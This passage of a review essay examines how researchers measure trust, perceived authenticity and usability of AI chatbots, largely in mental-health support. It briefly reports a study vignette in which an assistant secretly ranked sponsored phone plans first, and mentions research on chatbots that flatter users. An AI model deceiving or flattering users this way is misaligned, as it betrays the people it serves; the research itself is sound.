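The order of the items may contribute, since people who have just said a system isn't deceptive may find it easy to call it reliable. The wording could have the same effect in any order, because most people have no reason to call an ordinary app underhanded. A user with no real opinion might mark 1 for "deceptive" and "underhanded" because the words seem far too strong, and 4 for the other ten items. With the negative items reversed, her total would be 54, halfway from neutral to the mild trust of the patient above, although she has only declined to call the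 software deceptive or underhanded.

This kind of bias matters less when people rate two chatbots on the same form, because it should raise both scores. It matters more when a paper reports a score for only one chatbot and concludes from a total above 48 that people trust it.

Many researchers also edit the scale. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the original items of the questionnaires they use, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Some researchers also shorten the scale. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire about chatbots that flatter their users, researchers used three of the twelve trust items and a five-point agreement scale. An average of 4 means agreement on that scale but is the midpoint of the original seven-point scale. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025),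 which covers the trust scale, warns that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it. Changes may be sensible, since "I can trust the system" is an awkward item to use about a conversation, but they make scores harder to compare across studies.

### The alternatives

Twelve items are too many for someone who has to answer them after every session. McGrath and colleagues therefore looked for the items that best represented the whole scale and best predicted whether people meant to follow a system's recommendations. The familiarity item correlated least with the rest of the scale, at 0.39 or less. The three items that stood out make up the Short Trust in Automation Scale. They cover whether people feel confident in the assistant, consider it reliable and can trust it. A person's score is the average of the three answers, from 1 to 7, and no item is reverse-scored.

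To test the short scale, the researchers had people read about an AI assistant that recommends phone plans. In one experiment, the assistant had previously either found the reader a good plan or picked one with poor reception and too little data. Average trust on the short scale was 5.22 for the good assistant and 2.66 for the bad one, a difference of 2.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 on the full scale.

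In another experiment, the bad assistant had put sponsored plans at the top of the list without telling the customer. McGrath and colleagues had dropped every item about integrity from the short scale, but its average was still much lower for the bad assistant (2.92) than for the good one (5.30). The short scale can therefore show a sharp drop in trust, but not whether incompetence or dishonesty caused it. Readers also knew about the sponsorship only because they had read about it in the story. As with usability scores, a deception that users never noticed would not change the rating.

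The short scale had an alpha of 0.97, roughly what one would expect from three rewordings of the same statement. It measures general trust well and takes users very little time, so it suits developers who want to track trust weekly.

Moritz Körber's questionnaire, which grew out of research on automated driving, is longer and more analytical. Its nineteen items cover reliability and competence, how understandable and predictable the system is, familiarity, the developers' intentions, trust in the system itself, and propensity to trust, which is the rater's general readiness to trust automated systems. Propensity can matter a lot. In McGrath and colleagues' experiment on performance, it correlated at 0.73 with trust in the phone-plan assistant among people who read about the good version. Readiness to trust other people was mostly unrelated to trust in AI.

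Propensity to trust is useful as a separate score. If one chatbot gets higher trust ratings than another, a researcher can check whether its users were more trusting to begin with. Averaging propensity into the total would defeat this purpose, because a chatbot with more trusting users would score higher for that reason alone.

Robert Hoffman and colleagues wrote their trust scale for explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their output. Its eight items cover, among other things, whether the system works well, whether its outputs are predictable, whether the user can count on it to be correct, and whether it does the task better than a novice human. The comparison with a novice is sensible for software that classifies images, but in counselling it is hard to know who the novice is. A user who marks "strongly agree" could be thinking of a trainee in her first week, a kind neighbour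 or a frightened parent.

Despite its name, the Facets of System Trustworthiness scale measures how trustworthy a system seems to its users, not how trustworthy it is. Scharowski and colleagues call this perceived trustworthiness, and criticize some trust questionnaires for measuring it instead of trust. The difference can matter because a client may judge a chatbot to be competent and honest and still be unwilling to depend on it.

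Newer questionnaires address language models directly. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive conversations between people and AI, includes answers to a trust questionnaire that covers whether people feel at ease with language models and share their ideas with them freely. These items are closer to what happens in counselling than items about dependability. In another item, people rate whether they generally trust a model's results but make the final decision themselves, and agreement counts as high trust. I find this item hard to interpret, since someone could agree with it mainly because they insist on checking everything.

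For *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), researchers gathered 63 items from existing questionnaires, including some about emotional trust between people, and then interviewed users to find aspects of trust that the items didn't cover. This is a reasonable way to begin, because most of the older scales were written before people confided in automated systems.

### What the items leave out in counselling

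A person choosing a counsellor wants to know whether the counsellor cares about her, will keep her secrets and will know what to do if she becomes suicidal. The twelve items of the Jian scale barely touch on any of this, partly because the researchers dropped some relevant terms while developing it. They eliminated "confidential" and "security in caring response" after the seven students' ratings. "Benevolence" survived that round but was not among the final 30 words. These were reasonable decisions for a questionnaire about operating machines, where confidentiality is not a concern.

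Some other questionnaires cover benevolence. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* includes the item "Smart (AI) technology cares about our well-being". But adding such an item may not produce a separate measure of perceived care. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an eleven-item trust scale covering benevolence, integrity and competence. After adjustment for measurement error, benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so the researchers merged them. People seem to form a single impression of whether an AI is nice and honest, so separate items mostly measure the same thing.

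Körber has a better way of asking about benevolence, which is to have people rate whether the developers take their well-being seriously. A company can have intentions, and it makes decisions users may have views on, such as whether the chatbot should encourage a lonely person to keep chatting. But few users know much about the company, so their answers may reflect its reputation more than its conduct.

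Confidentiality is similarly hard to measure with these questionnaires. The closest item in *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* is about whether the technology is honest and does not misuse the information it has about its users. The Jian scale includes "The system provides security", which one client might take to mean passwords and another to mean feeling safe. Even a perfectly worded item would record only whether a conversation feels private, as the privacy item on Borsci's chatbot scale does.

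The most serious gap in these questionnaires is safety in a crisis. The nearest item on the Jian scale is about harmful or injurious outcomes, and people have to predict the future to answer it. The man whose chatbot told him to stay off trains would mark 1, because he expects no harm. Hoffman's scale has an item about feeling safe, but it refers to getting the right answers. Most users have never told the chatbot that they want to die, so they are rating its behaviour in an emergency from ordinary conversations about work and sleep.

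Users could reasonably judge whether a chatbot recognises its limits. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, wrote items for eight characteristics of a good partner in a shared task, including knowing one's own limitations. A client can notice whether the chatbot ever suggested talking to a doctor, but establishing that it would do so at the right moment takes a test with realistic crisis messages.

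### When a system is easy to use but hard to trust

Two studies from 2026, neither about mental health, suggest that usability and trust ratings do not always rise and fall together, so there is reason to collect both.

In *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot*, Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev (2026) studied an assistant that turns written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Five experts from one organisation tried it for two weeks. They gave it 67.2 out of 100 on the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire, but 48.8% on eight trust items adapted from Hoffman's scale.

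The 48.8% is a rescaled average rating, not the share of experts who trusted the assistant. The item averages in the paper work out at 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted so that 1 becomes 0% and 5 becomes 100%. Dividing by 5 instead would have given 59%, just short of the 60% they suggest as a threshold for acceptable trust. The size of the gap between usability and trust also doesn't mean much, since it is easier to agree that a chatbot is friendly than that its output is always correct.

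The individual items are more informative. On average, the experts rated ease of use 4.0 out of 5 but rated being able to count on correct results 1.8, with little disagreement. They did not suspect the assistant of bad intentions, and most thought it would do better than an inexperienced person. However, they had seen it leave out parts of long processes and make changes they had not asked for. With five people, 67.2 and 48.8 are rough figures, but the explanation for the gap is convincing because the experts could point to the errors.

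In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, spent about 15 minutes using a system that helps write literature reviews. Usability averaged 3.78 out of 5 and trust 3.02. The usability score combines several items, but the trust score comes from one question about how far people trusted the generated summaries and reports without additional human checking.

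That is a demanding question, and a low rating is arguably correct for a tool that can misreport research. Islam and colleagues worried that trust was too high. The average was close to neutral, but 22 of the 63 participants marked 4 or 5 after 15 minutes and without completing a review. Participants who trusted the unchecked output more tended to expect larger time savings (a correlation of 0.30), which suggests that both answers partly reflected enthusiasm for AI in general.

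A gap between usability and trust ratings may reflect a problem with the system, if it deserves more trust than it gets, or good judgment by its users, if it doesn't. The two ratings may also agree when they should differ. Lauer's experts distrusted the diagrams because they knew what a correct diagram looks like. The man with panic attacks doesn't know what correct advice looks like, so his high marks for both usability and trust would not be evidence that the trust was deserved.

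A trust rating also does not measure what people go on to do. For this reason, in an experiment on checking AI-generated answers, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured self-reported trust separately from the share of answers that people accepted.

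## Does a reply feel less authentic when people know AI wrote it?

Perceived authenticity is a judgment of a single message, whereas trust questionnaires measure how people judge a whole system. A patient might find the comments on her homework touching, then feel differently about the same words after learning that a language model wrote them. Researchers have tried to measure this change, mostly by asking members of the public to rate short written replies. On average, people rate a reply lower when they think AI wrote it. The difference is often small, though, and in several experiments people preferred the AI's text to the human alternative by enough that it still rated higher when they knew its source.

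### What raters may mean by "authentic"

Someone who calls a reply authentic may mean that it sounds human, that the writer seems sincere, or that real feeling and effort lie behind it. A reply can have one of these qualities without the others. A bored receptionist's "sorry to hear that" sounds human but not sincere, and a chatbot's reply can seem sincere even to a reader who is certain that the chatbot feels nothing.

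*User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* quotes people who had used a chatbot for stress. One found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying, and another would not trust software that cannot feel emotions. A third recognised that it was software but still felt that it was making an effort to understand. Although all three knew they were talking to a chatbot, the first two would probably give it a low authenticity rating because it had no feelings, while the third might give it a high one because the tone was right.

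Most researchers let raters decide which sense of "authentic" applies. Jain, Pareek and Carlbring (2024), in *Revealing the source*, collected a single authenticity rating from 1 to 5 for each reply. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, used one statement, "The response felt authentic." With only one item, researchers can't calculate Cronbach's alpha or check whether raters understood "authentic" the same way.

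Many of the better experiments measured empathy rather than authenticity, so they are only indirect evidence here. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) measured three kinds of empathy, using one item they wrote themselves for each. Cognitive empathy is recognising what someone feels, motivational empathy is wanting to help, and emotional empathy is sharing the feeling. The emotional empathy item comes closest to authenticity in the sense of real feeling: "The author seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee."

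Even this item mostly measures how a text reads. In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, people who believed AI had written the advice rated its emotional empathy 3.08 out of 5 on average. Anyone who took the item literally and thought that AI has no emotions should have chosen 1.

Wenger and colleagues had people rate how much effort went into replies from humans and from ChatGPT, and told them truthfully which was which. ChatGPT's replies got higher effort ratings in all four studies, even though it writes a reply in seconds. People may have been judging how thorough the replies looked. In the first two studies, five research assistants had written 40 replies each, so fatigue may well have shown in some of the human replies.

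### Separating the text from the label

When readers compare a ChatGPT reply with a therapist's without knowing who wrote each one, the comparison tests the text but not how they would react if they knew. To test how beliefs about who wrote a reply affect readers, a researcher can give everyone the same ChatGPT reply and tell half of them that a therapist wrote it. That experiment doesn't test whether ChatGPT writes better replies than therapists. If the researcher instead labels each reply with its true author, both the text and the label differ, so either could explain the result.

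The solution is to cross the two, so that some people see each text with its true label and others see it with the wrong one. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, did this with 65 medical questions from the online forum Reddit, which physicians had answered there and ChatGPT had answered for an earlier study. Each of 1,454 Americans read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. The averages were:

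| Actual author | Readers told a physician wrote it | Readers told a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's text was ahead by 1.07 points under the physician label and 0.97 under the chatbot label, an average of 1.02. The chatbot label cost ChatGPT's replies 0.35 points and the physicians' replies 0.25, an average of 0.30. With honest labels, ChatGPT therefore led by 3.30 − 2.58 = 0.72, which is the text's advantage minus the label's penalty:

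0.72 = 1.02 − 0.30.

This subtraction holds for any experiment with the same four cells, and it explains why studies with honest labels can seem to contradict each other. AI replies are rated above human ones when the text's advantage exceeds the label penalty, and below them when the penalty is larger. The two can also cancel out, as in an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which people described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports that AI replies did better overall in that experiment and replies labelled as AI did worse, so people given honestly labelled replies felt equally heard by humans and AI.

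The advantage Ruben and colleagues found for ChatGPT's text depends heavily on which physicians it was compared with. These were volunteers answering strangers on a forum, and trained coders rated their replies as far more hurried than ChatGPT's (2.42 against 1.11 on a three-point scale). Physicians writing to their own patients might do much better. The label penalty doesn't have this problem, because it comes from comparing identical texts. But the researchers excluded people who misremembered the stated author, which left 978 readers in the physician-label groups and only 476 in the chatbot-label groups. If chatbot-label readers failed this check more often, the two sets of readers may no longer have been comparable.

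### The same replies, six months apart

Psychologist Per Carlbring of Stockholm University and colleagues in India tested the effect of disclosing who wrote a reply by having people rate the same replies twice. The researchers picked ten problems that participants had described from their own lives. Master's students in clinical psychology wrote the human replies, and ChatGPT wrote the others. One participant lacked the motivation to carry out plans. The human reply suggested starting with something tiny, such as getting up an hour earlier, followed by a reward. ChatGPT's reply first acknowledged the frustration, then recommended smaller goals and mentioned that a therapist could help with any underlying depression.

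In the first round, 140 people rated both replies to each problem without knowing that AI was involved. Six months later, 111 of them rated the replies again, and this time the researchers told them the source of each. These are the average totals over the ten replies, on a scale from 10 to 50:

| Quality | ChatGPT, source hidden | Human, source hidden | ChatGPT, source disclosed | Human, source disclosed |
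|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 36.33 | 33.72 | 34.85 | 37.66 |
| Professionalism | 36.18 | 32.26 | 36.85 | 35.83 |
| Practicality | 36.73 | 34.02 | 36.24 | 37.05 |

In the first round, ChatGPT's replies scored significantly higher than the human replies on authenticity, practicality and professionalism. In the second, the only significant difference was on authenticity, where the human replies led (d = 0.45). The gap moved toward the human replies on all three qualities, by 5.4 points on authenticity, 3.5 on practicality and 2.9 on professionalism, although Jain and colleagues describe a shift on authenticity only.

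After participants learned who wrote each reply, ChatGPT's ratings hardly changed, while the human counsellors' ratings rose by about half a standard deviation. This is surprising because participants had assumed in the first round that human counsellors wrote everything. Disclosure therefore changed their beliefs only about ChatGPT's replies, so one would expect ChatGPT's ratings to fall and the human ratings to stay the same.

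Human advice may seem more valuable once people know that the alternative is a machine, and this contrast effect could explain why the human replies' authenticity ratings rose. But the study had no control group that rated the replies again after six months without learning the sources, so time could also be responsible. If time had no effect, disclosure raised the human replies' authenticity totals by 3.9 points and lowered ChatGPT's by 1.5. If participants had instead become generous enough over time to add 3.9 points to every total, disclosure had no effect on the human replies and lowered ChatGPT's by 5.4 points. The data fit both explanations equally well.

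The 5.4-point change in the gap is the same under either explanation, so it is the more reliable result. It would still be misleading if time had affected the two kinds of text differently, for instance if participants had used ChatGPT between rounds and grown tired of its style. The 29 people who dropped out may also have had different tastes from those who stayed. The researchers could have checked this by comparing each person's ratings across the two rounds, but they couldn't match them because some participants were anonymous.

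*AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later experiment by two of the three researchers, Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain. They asked 84 graduate students in clinical psychology to rate three transcripts of real therapy and three from a customised ChatGPT for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. With the sources hidden, the AI transcripts got higher ratings on all three. The researchers then swapped the labels, and the students preferred the AI transcripts that they thought were human. Finally, the researchers revealed the true sources, and the human transcripts got higher ratings on all three.

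The round with swapped labels is weaker evidence than the last round, because the text and the label both favoured the same transcripts. In the last round, the students preferred the human transcripts even though these had lost the blind comparison. But by then the students had read the same six transcripts twice and had just learned that the researchers had misled them. They were also training for the job that the AI was imitating, and may not have wanted to prefer its transcripts once they knew which ones it had written.

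### Changing only the label

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, avoided these problems by giving everyone AI-written replies and varying only the label. Across nine studies with 6,282 people, participants described an emotional situation and got a reply labelled as coming from a human or an AI. Those who thought a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading it. The result held for different language models and for longer and shorter replies.

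The Hebrew University Psychology Department's news item *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) adds that people found the messages more "authentic" when they thought a human wrote them. The paper's abstract mentions empathy, support and emotions but not authenticity, so it is safer to treat the result as a finding about empathy.

The effect of labelling a reply as AI-written depended on what the reply emphasised. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a set of studies in which AI wrote replies that emphasised understanding, shared feeling or care. The label made almost no difference to replies that emphasised understanding, but those that emphasised shared feeling or care did better when labelled as human. That makes sense if people accept that software can work out why they are upset but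 doubt that it is upset for them. Some participants chose to wait for a human to read about their experience even though they knew they would get no reply.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first experiment as a class project at Stanford University, with a newer model and 272 people. Participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, were told that either another participant or an AI was writing a reply, and after 60 seconds read a reply that was always written by AI. The human label raised empathy ratings by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. Average ratings were still above 8 out of 10 in both groups, so people who knew they were reading AI text generally found it very empathic.

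Rubin and colleagues also found that the more people suspected AI had helped write a supposedly human reply, the less empathic and supportive they rated it. If suspicion caused the lower ratings, this would matter a great deal for therapists who use AI drafts. But the researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so some people may have found the reply cold first and then suspected AI. Zhao found no significant effect of suspicion, although her smaller sample could easily have missed one.

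Better evidence on AI help comes from *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024). The researchers showed 2,280 people the same answers to four medical questions, one of them about agoraphobia, and randomly named the author as a physician, an AI, or a physician working with AI. In the first of their two experiments, the AI label lowered empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations and reliability ratings by 0.28. The joint label lowered them by about as much (0.26 and 0.29). Neither label changed how easy people found the answers to understand.

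The joint label was accurate, because ChatGPT drafted the answers and a physician edited them. A treatment programme that truthfully tells patients "your therapist wrote this with AI" may therefore lose as much perceived warmth as one that sends them unedited AI comments. However, the readers were judging a stranger's exchange with an unknown physician, and patients who already know their therapist may be more forgiving.

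People often avoid seeking help because they fear being judged. *Judgmental Bot* (Raimi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on whether people see chatbots as judgmental. In the design that TechTarget describes in *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental*, nearly 2,000 people read messages between a therapist and a fictional client with depression. Some were told that the therapist was human and others that it was a chatbot. The messages were identical, but people found the chatbot more judgmental, even though a machine can't think less of anyone. Those who did were less willing to use the service, tell it things or follow its recommendations.

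The researchers then interviewed 41 people to find out why. The interviewees mostly used "judgmental" to mean that the chatbot rushed to a conclusion without grasping the problem. Temple University's *Study questions whether chatbots are more judgmental their human counterparts* (2025) adds that they thought chatbots incapable of empathy, compassion or validating their feelings. The result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because people doubted that the chatbot had understood the client and weren't accusing it of moral disapproval.

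Raimi suggests that chatbots stop claiming to know how users feel and instead say that they haven't had the experience but can pass on what helped others. This might make a reply more sincere but less warm. Researchers who measured only empathy could then conclude that the change had failed, which is a reason to ask about sincerity separately.

### Where the label mattered less

Festor and colleagues expected the usual result, that people rate advice lower when it is labelled as AI-written, but they mostly didn't find it. They used 100 short pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In their first experiment, 641 people each rated up to five pieces after being told that humans had written them, that AI had, or nothing about the author. Whatever the label, AI-written advice got higher ratings for overall quality, cognitive empathy and motivational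 empathy, and about the same ratings for emotional empathy. The label had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

The researchers had excluded almost a third of the original participants for failing to recall the instructions, including what they had been told about who wrote the advice. So in the second experiment, with 500 people, they repeated the authorship label on every page and added a picture of a robot or of people. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 and of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. It had no significant effect on ratings of cognitive or motivational empathy. The actual author again made no significant difference to ratings of emotional empathy, but AI-written advice still scored higher on the other three measures.

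The type of empathy therefore matters in both lines of research. Rubin and colleagues found a penalty for replies that expressed shared feeling or care, while Festor and colleagues found one for shared feeling but not clearly for care. This discrepancy may be smaller than it looks, because Festor and colleagues counted a difference only if p was below 0.01, and the effect on motivational empathy (care) just missed that threshold at 0.012. Even in their first experiment, each of the eight averages was slightly higher with the human label than with the AI label, by 0.04 to 0.22 points. Together, these results point to a small penalty rather than none.

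There are also good reasons to expect a smaller penalty here. Festor and colleagues picked texts that earlier readers had judged most likely to be human, and GPT-4, which wrote half of them, had been told to sound human. Rubin's participants read replies to their own troubles, whereas Festor's judged advice to somebody else, and a writer's concern probably matters more to the person it is meant for.

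People can still rate AI replies higher when they bring their own troubles and know the source, which counts against that explanation. In the last of Wenger and colleagues' studies, 148 people described six situations from their lives and chose whether a human or an AI should reply to each. They chose a human 58% of the time. Each person then got one honestly labelled reply from each source they had chosen. On average, they rated the AI replies about a quarter of a point higher both on empathy and on how heard they felt.

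AI's lead in ratings depends on how good the human replies are. When research assistants wrote the human replies, AI led by 0.83 points on empathy. In another study, which used a selection of the best human replies, including some by trained crisis responders, the lead was only 0.18. AI did not reliably beat good human replies on authenticity or on how connected people felt to the responder, so readers can apparently find an AI reply more empathetic than a human one without finding it more authentic.

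Nearly all of this evidence concerns single replies, but *The Illusion of Empathy* analysed 155 whole conversations. It found that people rated chatbots higher than human partners for conversational quality but lower for empathy. Warm phrases that work well in a single reply may become less effective when repeated throughout a conversation.

### Can readers tell who wrote a reply?

Hiding the source of a reply would achieve little if readers could easily recognise AI text. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could, using 18 short scenes from couple therapy. Thirteen experts, most of them clinical psychologists, wrote replies, and so did ChatGPT. Each of 830 people then read one reply to each scene, rated it on five statements about good therapy, and guessed its author.

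Participants correctly identified the source of 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's, where random guessing would give 50%. They guessed "therapist" for 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 48.8% of ChatGPT's, and this difference of only 7.3 points is a better measure of how well they could tell the two apart. Hatch and colleagues emphasise the difference of about 5 points between the two accuracy rates, but that mainly reflects a habit of guessing "therapist".

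Accuracy varied a lot between replies. About 78% of readers correctly attributed one therapist's reply, but only 33% did so for another, and the rest thought ChatGPT had written it. People seem to have had ideas about what AI writing looks like that were often wrong.

An ordinary chatbot reply might be easier to spot than those in the contest, because the therapists and ChatGPT were both told that readers would try to identify them, and judges had picked the entries from a larger pool. Experience also helps people recognise AI. In *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy*, raters skilled in therapy reliably recognised AI sessions and disliked them, while unskilled raters could not tell them from human ones.

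Hatch and colleagues noticed afterwards that readers rated replies higher when they thought a therapist had written them (an average of 29.5 on a scale from 5 to 35) than when they thought ChatGPT had (23.8). This gap covers 19% of the scale, whereas the randomly assigned label in Ruben and colleagues' experiment moved empathy ratings by 7.5% of their scale. The studies differ in many ways, but much of the extra gap in Hatch and colleagues' study probably arose because the ratings influenced the guesses. Participants rated each reply before guessing its author, and those who disliked it may have concluded that a machine wrote it.

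Replies that therapists wrote but readers attributed to ChatGPT got the lowest ratings, 22.7 on average. Therapists can therefore seem artificial even when they write all their feedback themselves, and hiding the source of a reply would not protect them if a patient suspects AI wrote it.

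## How do users rate AI support?

Users generally find mental-health chatbots easy to use, but they give lower ratings for how personal and deep the conversations felt. Someone who uses a chatbot for weeks can also notice that it repeats itself or forgets what they told it earlier, which readers in most authenticity experiments can't.

### Four chatbots

In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested an early chatbot from Spring Health, the American company they worked for. They recruited 125 adults with at least mild anxiety or depression, excluding anyone who was in therapy or had recent suicidal thoughts. Participants had access to the chatbot for two weeks and earned $50 for each week they used it for an hour.

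Held, Pridgen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, gave 61 adults free access to the chatbot Socrates 2.0 for four weeks. Participants didn't need to have a mental-health problem. The chatbot comes from the researchers' own institution, Rush University Medical Center. It asks questions that help users examine a distressing belief. Users talk only to an AI "therapist", while a second AI suggests improvements to the dialogue and a third estimates whether the belief is changing. Participants used the chatbot 6.7 times on average.

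In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025), 130 people each had one session of 20 to 30 minutes in which they talked to Amanda about a problem in their relationship. Amanda is OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions to act as a relationship therapist.

In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (2026), Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues offered Romanian university students with milder symptoms four weekly group sessions and a chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude to use between sessions. Of 37 eligible students, 19 started and 17 finished.

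| Chatbot | Users | Usability | Working alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring Health's chatbot | 125 adults, two weeks | 75.0 of 100 (SD 13.6), adapted Intervention Usability Scale | Just above the midpoint |
| Socrates 2.0 | 61 adults, four weeks | SUS, item percentages only | 13.7 to 14.2 of 20 on each of three parts |
| Amanda | 130 adults, one session | 4.19 of 5, Chatbot Usability Questionnaire | 4.75 of 6 |
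| Student chatbot | 17 students, four weeks | 84.9 of 100 (SD 11.0), SUS | Not reported |

These scores come from three different usability questionnaires, so the students' chatbot was not necessarily the most usable. Amanda's 4.19 is an average on a 1-to-5 scale, equivalent to about 80 on the questionnaire's usual 0-to-100 scale. Mikkonen and colleagues doubted that the scale Spring Health adapted was valid for therapies, but a chatbot is more like the software described in the original SUS items than a therapy is.

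Held and colleagues reported what share of users gave a favourable answer to each SUS item. For example, 91.8% agreed that Socrates was easy to use and 73.8% that they would like to use it frequently. These percentages leave the SUS score itself wide open. A favourable answer earns 3 or 4 points and any other answer earns 0 to 2. Adding up the ten percentages shows that the average user gave 8.36 favourable answers out of ten, so the average score must lie between

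2.5 × (3 × 8.36) = 62.7 and 2.5 × (4 × 8.36 + 2 × 1.64) = 91.8.

The lower figure is below average for software in general, and the higher one is excellent. Most users liked the interface, but the percentages don't measure how much they liked it.

### Behind the totals

Spring Health's 75.0 indicates mild approval, but users were less positive on separate questions about the conversation. About 40% were neutral or negative about feeling deeply understood, and about 65% about whether the replies felt personalized. Fewer than half agreed that they liked interacting with the chatbot, and about 40% agreed that its replies helped their mental health.

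Users' comments help explain the low marks for personalization. One complained that "every response was starting with my name", which they found stiff. Others said the chatbot kept asking the same questions when a human would have changed direction. Personalization ratings fell between the first conversation and the end of the first week, which would be consistent with people needing several conversations to notice the repetition.

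Ratings of Amanda on individual items follow a similar pattern. The four items about navigation, ease of use, confusion and complexity averaged 4.5 out of 5, after reversing the negative ones. The four about whether its personality was realistic or robotic and whether it explained its purpose averaged 3.6. On a further set of questions about therapeutic skills, people gave Amanda 4.59 for not making them feel judged, but 3.55 for being human-like, 3.67 for exploring the issue in depth and 3.64 for offering new insights. On average, they leaned slightly towards agreeing that its responses were repetitive (3.15).

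The ratings are still favourable, and people may not need a chatbot to sound human. But someone who comes to Amanda about a recurring argument with a partner probably wants a new way of looking at it, and the ratings for providing one were weaker.

Averages can also hide rare failures. Vowels and colleagues found a possible safety concern in three of the transcripts, and Amanda explored it in only one. In one of the other two, a participant said they "feel like just giving up". If the participants in both missed cases had given every usability item the worst possible answer instead of an average one, Amanda's score would have dropped only from 4.19 to 4.14.

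Socrates got its lowest marks on a second questionnaire, written for health apps in general. Of its users, 97% agreed that it was easy to use and 85% were satisfied overall, but 62% agreed that it helped them manage their health effectively and 44% that it improved their access to health care services. Only 33% agreed that they could use Socrates with a poor or missing internet connection, but that is to be expected of an online chatbot.

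In interviews, some users found Socrates superficial or grew tired of its method, and one objected that it kept "asking me questions on my questions". Another had learned to predict the questions and no longer felt the need to open the app. Like the man who had finished his course for panic, this user could give a low rating on the SUS item about frequent use because the support had worked.

The student chatbot had the highest usability score of the four, but the 14 students who joined a focus group had many complaints. They disliked logging in with a password they received each time, being told repeatedly to "Breathe!", and having to explain things again. One stopped using the chatbot because it felt impersonal. Others valued having it late at night or found it easier to open up to than a group of strangers. One said it helped them calm down during something like a panic attack. Several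 preferred the group, where they could talk to other students with similar problems.

Tulbure and colleagues describe engagement as substantial, since the median student was active on 23 of 34 possible days. But the median number of messages over the whole period was only 15, so many "active" days probably involved no conversation. The 17 students sent between 0 and 197 messages each. The group's average SUS score of 84.9 is good evidence that the chatbot looked easy to use, but much weaker evidence about what it is like to confide in it.

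### What is an alliance with a program?

The Working Alliance Inventory is a well-established questionnaire based on Edward Bordin's 1979 theory. It scores goals, tasks and bond separately. *Effectiveness of Telepsychotherapy Versus Face-to-Face Psychological Intervention for Perinatal Anxiety*, a study of human therapy, defines the bond as the emotional bond and trust between therapist and patient. Chatbot studies often use a short, revised version of the inventory that clients fill in.

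Chatbots score quite well on therapeutic alliance. Dividing each of Socrates's three scores by its four items gives averages of 3.4 to 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, a study of the chatbot Clare, cites averages of 3.64 among 1,205 Wysa users and 3.8 for bond among 36,070 Woebot users, and calls such scores comparable to those in outpatient therapy and group cognitive behavioural therapy. Amanda's 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 6 would be 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it comes from a different questionnaire, with six items, and followed a single session.

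One good reason to use the measure is that its questions about goals and tasks don't require the partner to have feelings. A woman who wants to sleep better can sensibly judge whether a chatbot is working on her sleep or keeps steering her back to her childhood, and whether its exercises seem worth doing. Researchers have also long used the measure in human therapy, where better alliance is associated with better outcomes, so it is reasonable to test whether the same is true for chatbots.

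Alliance scores can also differ between products. According to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, users of the chatbot XiaoE reported a significantly stronger alliance than people given an e-book. Spring Health revised its chatbot between three successive groups of participants, and the second and third groups reported a stronger alliance than the first, possibly because of the revisions. Most other trials in the review measured only satisfaction or usability, which would be weaker evidence of whether user and chatbot were working towards the same goal.

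The bond score is harder to defend. One of its items is about whether the client feels that her therapist appreciates her. She can be wrong about what her therapist thinks, and researchers can ask him using the inventory's 36-item version for therapists. Nobody can fill in that version on behalf of Woebot. A language model could answer the 36 items, but there would be little reason to treat its answers as a report of how it regards the client. For a chatbot, the bond score therefore covers only the client's side of what was meant to be a relationship between two people.

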